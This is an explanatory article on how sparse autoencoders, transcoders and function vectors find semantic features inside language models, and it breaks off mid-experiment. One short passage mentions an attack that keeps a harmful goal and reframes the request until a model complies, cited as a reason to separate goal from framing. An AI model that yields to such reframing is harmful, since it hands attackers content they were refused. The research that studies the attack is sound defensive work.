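# Sparse autoencoders and function vectors: finding semantic features in language models and separating a request's goal from its framing

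## What is a semantic feature inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Developers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying what happens inside the network as it runs. Much of the field's work is a search for *features*, which are properties of the text, or of the words about to come, that the model represents in its internal numbers. A feature can be as shallow as "this word begins with w". It is semantic when it concerns meaning, for instance that a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge or that a film review is hostile.

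### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, $d$ is 512; in large models it can be in the tens of thousands. This first vector ignores context, so "bank" gets the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. The vector picks up context as it passes through the model's layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. Each token has its own residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

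The model alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, uses the weights to mix information from those tokens' streams, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. This is how the model uses a nearby "mud" or "fish" to interpret "bank" as a riverbank. The other kind of layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), follows attention and processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to size $d$. Each entry in the longer list is a *neuron*. The classic nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

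Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put this in one line. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after the $\ell$-th pair of layers is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Unrolled, $h_\ell$ is just the token's first vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far. At the end a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

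Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one attention head's contribution, or insert one from another run, and then run the rest of the model as usual. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector.

### Directions instead of neurons

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work looked for features in single neurons, with reference to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience. Some neurons do track one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as court citations in one text and baking instructions in another. Many attention heads are polysemantic too.

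There is no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream, such as the 37th, to mean anything. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Inside an MLP, the ReLU acts on each entry separately, which gives some reason to expect features there to line up with neurons.

Researchers therefore look for features as directions in activation space. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength $x_i$: $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ Researchers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A famous early example is word vectors, where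 "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

That example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on the usual analogy tests but under 30% on a larger one. They argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, layer, dataset and feature. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows why the feature matters. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that had learned Othello from records of games. Classifiers trained to predict the colour of the disc on each square were 62 to 75% accurate, while those trained to predict whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but by each disc's owner rather than its colour.

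There is plenty of evidence that some features are directions, but probably not all of them are. For example, language models appear to place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. This counterexample is open to argument, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that are each perfectly linear. A method that searches for directions can find features even if only some are directions, but nobody can call its list complete unless all of them are.

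Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car". The second, "any property a human understands", excludes whatever a model has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add that a feature must be causally relevant to what the model does, as well as predictive of the concept, a requirement that matters a good deal in practice.

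### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for why neurons are polysemantic is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with $d$. If a model stores features along these directions, each neuron must take part in many features.

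The smallest useful case fits on paper. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{red}=(1,0),\quad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. We store a colour by adding up the vectors of its active features. We read it back by taking the dot product of that sum with each vector and applying a ReLU.

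| Active features | Stored vector | Readings (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $(1, 0)$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | $(0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is perfect because the two false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them. With two active, it picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three equally active, the directions cancel, so white is indistinguishable from black. A dark red of strength 1/3 is also indistinguishable from a salmon pink made of full red with 2/3 each of green and blue. As long as at most two colours are active at once, the stored vector determines the colour uniquely.

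How much this loss matters depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. All three are then active together on one token in a million, and the loss hardly matters. If each were active on half of all tokens, they would be active together on one token in eight. Superposition therefore needs *sparsity*, which means that each feature is absent most of the time.

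Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a learned offset. In one experiment, the networks had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon.

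The ReLU is what makes this pay. Without it, the network's error behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative, and it always rises enough that storing an extra feature is never worth it. Add the ReLU, and with a single feature fully active the second sum becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap, like the −0.5 in the colour example, now costs nothing. A slightly negative $b_j$ wipes out small positive overlaps as well.

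This packing has limits. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable set of directions, the readout can with high probability identify the active features when the number active at once is up to the order of $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the total number of features. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features holds only up to the order of $\sqrt d$, which is about 23 features for a 512-dimensional stream, ignoring constants.

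All of this concerns toy networks, where the researchers chose the features and could check their results against them. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Space in the residual stream is certainly limited. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLPs in the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers were still debating the hypothesis in late 2026.

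### Tracking a concept and using it

Suppose a model's activation along some direction rises whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The model may use that direction when it writes about the bridge, or the direction may only correlate with something else the model uses. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a concept, cannot distinguish these cases because it detects only correlation. To find out whether the model uses the direction, a researcher has to change the activation along it and see whether the output changes.

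There are three standard ways to do this. Here $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is an activation, and $v\cdot h$ is the reading.

*Ablation* removes the direction, replacing $h$ with $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$, or else sets the reading to its average over many texts. Researchers ablate whole heads and neurons in the same way. If the behaviour breaks, that is evidence that it depended on the component. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) notes that setting a component to zero typically pushes a network outside the range of values it normally produces, so the behaviour may break merely because the next layer receives unusual input. Ablation can also make an important attention head look nearly idle, because other heads sometimes take over its job. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) quotes an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that these backups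 restore about 70% of the lost effect.

*Activation patching* replaces part of one run's activations with values from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what kind of information the test can locate. If the Louvre prompt were replaced with the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would locate components that carry information about the language of the text rather than the landmark.

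Patching from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which components are *sufficient* to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction shows which are *necessary*. If two components must work together, restoring only one of them does not bring back the answer, so the sufficiency test misses both.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, $h+\alpha v$, to push the model's behaviour one way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they held its strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the direction is a causal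 lever which the model exploits. The experiment shows that increasing the direction's strength changes the model's behaviour, but it does not establish that the model uses the direction in ordinary text, which never produces such a high value. Ablation or patching at normal strengths would be better evidence for that. Even if a direction passes every test, the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

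### Two methods, and the goal of a request

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It doesn't need a list of concepts to start from. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied this tool to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A *function vector*, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced, starts from a known task. Patching identifies the attention heads that carry the task, and the function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs. Adding it to the activations on a new prompt makes the model perform the task.

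*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) cites both methods as foundations for separating a prompt's *goal*, what the model is asked to do, from its *framing*, how the request is presented. In an example borrowed from the psychology of decisions, a treatment with "90% survival" is the same as one with "10% mortality". A request to explain the treatment to a patient has the same goal whichever phrase it uses, but the framing differs. The distinction matters for safety because an attacker can keep a harmful goal and rework its framing until a model complies. Goal and framing both affect the same activations, so to tell them apart a researcher would need directions along which the activations change with one but not when only the other changes.

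## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

To split an activation into features, a researcher has to work out which directions the model uses and, at the same time, how strongly each is active on a given token. The only evidence is the activations. This is a case of *sparse dictionary learning*, which vision researchers studied long before large language models existed.

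### Sparse dictionary learning

The problem starts from a large collection of vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and assumes that each is a weighted sum of a few vectors from an unknown set $g_1, g_2, \dots$:

$$x_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,g_j,\qquad \text{with most } a_{ij}=0.$$

The task is to recover the $g_j$, called the *dictionary*, from the $x_i$ alone. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the primary visual cortex encodes images in this way, using an *overcomplete* dictionary, which has more vectors than the space has dimensions. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied the idea to a language model in 2021, learning one dictionary for all layers of the residual stream. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tested sparse autoencoders on data whose true features they knew, and found that they could recover those features. Their report led to the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

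Another option is to train language models without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) by forcing neurons to fire rarely, in the extreme case one at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and the text has four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The team turned to decomposing models after training instead.

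Even when the dictionary is known, finding the weights is hard because the dictionary is overcomplete. A 512-dimensional activation gives 512 equations for perhaps 1,024 unknown weights, so there are infinitely many solutions. Asking for the solution with the fewest non-zero weights narrows the choice, but finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Classic algorithms approximate it by searching step by step, separately for each vector.

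Bricken and colleagues tried several of these and settled on the sparse autoencoder, which computes all the weights in one pass. It can handle billions of activations, which they thought necessary for a model trained on a large and varied body of text. They also worried that the classic algorithms were "too strong" and might extract features that are present in the activations in principle but that the model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is structured much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at reading features as those layers are.

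### Training the autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Usually its middle layer is narrower than the input, so it has to compress the input. A sparse autoencoder can have a middle layer wider than its input, but only a few entries of that layer may be non-zero at a time. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues on what sparse autoencoders are good for, traces them to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014. These early versions were trained on images and learned features such as edges.

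Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions, over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved the activations at one layer. They then trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these vectors, leaving the language model unchanged. Training each one took less than an hour on a single GPU.

The middle layer has $R$ times as many entries as the activation, where $R$ is a ratio that the researcher chooses. They tried values from 0.5 to 8. With $R=2$, an autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 1,024 dictionary features. The encoder computes their coefficients from an activation $x$:

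$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b).$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is the direction $f_i$ of one dictionary feature, so the coefficient $c_i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i\cdot x+b_i)$. This is the dot-product reading described earlier, with a learned offset added and negative results set to zero. In practice the offsets came out negative, so a reading has to clear a threshold before the feature counts as active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the same directions:

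$$\hat x=M^{\top}c=\sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Using one matrix for both steps is called *tying* the weights. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or close to, the direction the feature adds to the activation. Tying also halves the memory needed and gives each feature a single direction to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP layers.

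Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the *L1 norm*, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. Minimising the L1 norm tends to leave many coefficients at exactly zero, and because it changes gradually, it can be reduced through the small adjustments used in training. The number of non-zero coefficients, known as *L0*, is a more natural measure of sparsity, but it changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for this kind of training.

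Each row of $M$ must also have length 1. A direction twice as long would need only half the coefficient to make the same contribution, so without this rule the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by lengthening its directions, without making the code any sparser.

A larger $\alpha$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Cunningham and colleagues plotted one against the other and found a smooth curve with no kink to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

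The reconstructions also lost information that the model needs. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so this is like going from a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to a choice among 40.

### What the penalty does

The three colour directions from the previous section show why the squared error is not enough. Suppose that a dictionary contains exactly these three directions and the activation is pure red, $(1,0)$. The code $(1,0,0)$ rebuilds it perfectly. But equal amounts of all three colours cancel, so for any $t\ge 0$ the code

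$$(1+t,\;t,\;t)$$

rebuilds it perfectly too. The L1 norm of this code is $1+3t$, which is smallest at $t=0$, so the penalty rules out every code except red alone.

That answer is right only if the input was sparse. Salmon pink, $(1,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, and dark red, $(\tfrac13,0,0)$, produce the same activation. The L1 norms of the two codes are 7/3 and 1/3, so the loss is lower for dark red even when the model had stored pink. Sparsity is an assumption of the method, and the autoencoder will return sparse codes whether or not the assumption holds.

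The encoder cannot recover every combination of features exactly. When red and green are both fully active, the code with the lowest L1 norm among those that rebuild the activation is $(1,1,0)$, but a tied encoder with no offset gives $(0.5,0.5,0)$, half the right strength. No other encoder weights fix this for every pair. To measure red correctly when either green or blue is added, red's encoder vector would have to be at right angles to both, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. A step-by-step search could find $(1,1,0)$. Bricken and colleagues had this kind of gap in mind, because a model's own MLP layer, with a single ReLU step, could not recover the pair exactly either.

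The L1 penalty also causes a fault called *shrinkage*. Take one feature with a true strength of 1 and a direction that the autoencoder has already learned perfectly. If $c$ is its coefficient, the loss is

$$(1-c)^2+\alpha c.$$

Setting the derivative $-2(1-c)+\alpha$ to zero gives $c=1-\alpha/2$, which is 0.9 when $\alpha=0.2$. The true value, $c=1$, has a loss of 0.20, while $c=0.9$ has a loss of $0.01+0.18=0.19$. For a feature of true strength $g$, the best coefficient is $g-\alpha/2$, so every feature loses the same amount and weak features lose the largest share. A feature of strength 0.2 is halved, and any feature below 0.1 is set to zero.

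Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and checked it on Pythia-70M, using a dictionary of 2,048 features for each layer. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. Statisticians know this effect as shrinkage from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

To repair this, they froze the encoder, gave each feature an adjustable scale, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. This cut the squared error by 9% and removed 24% of the extra perplexity. The simple derivation implies that a feature's frequency should make no difference, but features that were active more often needed more scaling up.

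### Later designs

Bricken and colleagues published within weeks of Cunningham and colleagues. They studied a language model with only one layer and 512 MLP neurons, but they trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations. Their dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features. They found that more training data gave sharper features.

They did not tie the encoder and decoder weights. In their autoencoders, features with similar meanings had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart. One group of three features, for example, responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. The separation helped the encoder distinguish between similar features, because it has to detect each one while ignoring the others, whereas the decoder only has to describe what each feature adds to the activation. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another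 one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each feature's encoder and decoder directions, where 1 would mean identical directions.

Another fault is the *dead feature*, which is not active on any text and so wastes space in the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues found so many in MLP layers that a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of its features active enough to interpret. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices reduced the number of dead features.

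Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features at four points during training. They pointed each one at an activation that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly, and were more likely to choose the activations it rebuilt worst. Dead features become a bigger problem in larger dictionaries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that only 12 million features were alive in a 34-million-feature dictionary trained at Anthropic. In their own tests at OpenAI, up to 90% of features died when nothing was done to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error.

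Most of the other redesigns of 2024 dealt with shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that the encoder's output does two jobs. It determines which features are active, and it estimates how strong they are. The penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. Their *gated* autoencoder gives each feature $i$ two encoder directions, $u_i$ to detect it and $v_i$ to estimate its strength, with a learned offset for each ($r_i$ and $s_i$):

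$$c_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot x+s_i) & \text{if } u_i\cdot x+r_i>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty applies only to the detection reading, $u_i\cdot x+r_i$, so it does not lower the strength. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders used half as many active features as the older kind to rebuild activations about as well, but each training step took 50% more computation.

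If $u_i$ and $v_i$ differ only in length, the encoder reduces to one matrix followed by a *JumpReLU*, which sets a reading to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The *TopK* function, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. The table compares these functions on four made-up readings. A and B are really active, and C's small positive reading is interference from them.

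| Feature | Raw reading | ReLU | ReLU, offset lowered by 0.2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | TopK, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain ReLU either lets the false reading through or weakens the true ones in removing it. JumpReLU and TopK can remove the false reading without weakening the true ones. However, TopK uses the same $k$ for every token, so a token with three real features would lose one in this example. The BatchTopK variant sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

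In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself. In the one-feature case, the loss becomes $(g-c)^2$ plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ if $c$ is above zero. Reducing $c$ below $g$ now adds error without lowering the penalty, unless $c$ reaches zero. The best coefficient is therefore $g$, with no shrinkage, when $g^2>\lambda$, and zero otherwise.

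The obstacle was to learn the thresholds. Moving $\theta$ slightly usually makes no difference to the loss on a given activation, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change, however, because a few readings cross the threshold. For feature $i$ its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i}=\big(\mathbb E[I_i\mid \pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

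Here $\pi_i$ is the raw reading, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of readings at the threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction error increases when a feature at the threshold drops out. Training raises the threshold as long as dropping such features adds less error than the penalty $\lambda$ it removes. The method estimates the slope from readings within a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

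In tests on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU autoencoders rebuilt activations better than gated ones at the same sparsity, and at least as well as TopK. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more features than gated autoencoders that were active on over 10% of tokens. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000.

Pressure for sparsity can also leave gaps in a general feature such as "mathematics", because a more specific feature such as "algebra" activates instead on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption. *Matryoshka* dictionaries, named after the nested Russian dolls, address it by rebuilding the activation several times, first with a small block of features and then with larger blocks that each contain the previous one. The first block must rebuild the activation reasonably well alone,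 which favours general features there and leaves the details to features added later.

### Dictionary size and public collections

No autoencoder design determines how many features the dictionary should have. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has fewer features than the data, and some of the data's features tend to occur together, the autoencoder merges parts of those features into one direction. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold in language models.

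Dictionary size has no natural upper limit either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, and so rebuild each one perfectly with a single active feature. It would get ideal scores for accuracy and sparsity but explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there may be no correct number of features, and that larger dictionaries may show the same features at a finer resolution.

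Gao and colleagues trained the largest dictionary in their study on GPT-4, with 16 million features and 40 billion tokens of text. They tested it by running GPT-4 on the reconstructions in place of the real activations. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream harms a model so severely that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when running on the reconstructions. They estimated 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, which shows that the autoencoder missed information that matters a great deal to the model's predictions.

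Few groups can afford to train dictionaries at this scale, so much research relies on public collections. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July 2024, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders that together cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The set has over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, describes autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned to follow instructions. On most layers the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million features. The target number of active features per token ranges from 10 to 150.

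These autoencoders combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and their encoders start as copies of their decoders but can diverge from them. The sparsity penalty pulls L0 towards a chosen target, and a second penalty on very frequent features can eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also fine-tuned a few of the autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations, which Cunningham and colleagues had proposed as a next step in 2023.

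TopK is also still widely used. Peng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a common choice, with small variations to counter dead features and absorption. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it with $k=64$ on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Dictionaries now often have hundreds of thousands or millions of features, according to Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026). Nobody can read that many one at a time, so they built a tool for browsing them, described in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. Their example was a smaller public dictionary of 36,864 features from the research group EleutherAI. Designing new architectures seems to have become less of a priority. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about it than about using existing architectures to study circuits and debug strange behaviour in models.

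### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* has the same parts and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. It is therefore a wider, sparser substitute for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show what this makes possible. For two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier one to the later one is

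$$z\,(f_{\text{dec}}\cdot f'_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $z$ is the earlier feature's coefficient, $f_{\text{dec}}$ its decoder direction and $f'_{\text{enc}}$ the later feature's encoder direction. Only $z$ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection between the two features on every input. With ordinary autoencoders on either side of an MLP, the connection runs through a large number of neurons and changes from one text to the next. In GPT-2 small, the same kind of calculation showed that the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggested that it detects Eastern European surnames, before anyone had looked at the texts that activate it.

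A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that works on several layers together. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, one feature can persist through many layers. Separate autoencoders would have to learn it again at each layer, but a crosscoder can represent it once. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it cannot use information from later layers. A *cross-layer transcoder* extends the transcoder in the same way, predicting the MLP outputs of many layers from their inputs. These models take a lot of compute because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and limited their crosscoders to four layers of each model.

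## Are the features meaningful, and does the model use them?

The autoencoder's training loss doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the language model uses it. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether features are meaningful by checking whether a written description of a feature could be used to predict when it is active. To test whether the model uses them, they changed features inside the model and measured how its output changed.

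### Scoring a description

They took their scoring method from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who had devised it for neurons. For each feature in Pythia-70M, they recorded its coefficient on every token of 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received five of the fragments on which the feature was most active, along with the numbers, and wrote an explanation of what activates the feature. GPT-3.5 then used that explanation to predict the numbers on ten new fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values, so a useless explanation scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

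These are the scores of the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary. The features are in arbitrary order, so nobody picked these five for being clear.

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
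| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, so a polysemantic feature can score highly if its description lists several of its meanings. The highest-scoring description names unrelated things. The legal feature sounds like a single concept but scores only 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability scores of 150 dictionary features with those of 150 directions from each of four other sources: single entries of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds directions at right angles to each other along which the activations vary most. ICA finds directions whose readings are as independent of each other as possible. The dictionary features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA directions scored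 about as well, and in layer 5, the last, the dictionary features had almost no advantage. In the MLP layers, many dictionary features were also easier to interpret than neurons, though dead features limited the comparison.

The decline could mean that autoencoders work less well in late layers, but the test may also be flawed. Late features often help predict the next token, and the test gave GPT-4 only the text that activated a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. One feature in the last layer is easy to understand from its effect on the output, because the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis.

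Including highly active fragments also makes the task easier, since a rough description is enough to tell them from random text. With random fragments alone, all scores were much lower, but the dictionary features still scored highest, especially in early layers. PCA might also have scored lower because a PCA direction counts as active on about half of all activations, while a dictionary feature has to exceed a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues gave PCA and ICA a similar limit on how many directions could be active at once, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

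Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as large ones, so a high average score cannot show that a dictionary is complete or has undone superposition.

### Who received the snack?

To test whether the model uses the features, Cunningham and colleagues chose a task called *indirect object identification*. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the coefficients $\bar c_{i,j}$ of each feature $j$ at each token $i$. Then they ran it on the original sentence and replaced each activation $x_i$ at one layer with

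$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_{j\in F}(\bar c_{i,j}-c_{i,j})\,f_j,$$

where $F$ is the set of features they chose to patch. Suppose that one feature stands for "Bob" and has a coefficient of 2 in the original sentence and 0 in the other, while a "Vanessa" feature has the reverse. Patching both adds $2f_{\text{Vanessa}}-2f_{\text{Bob}}$ to the activation. The rest of the activation stays as it was, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

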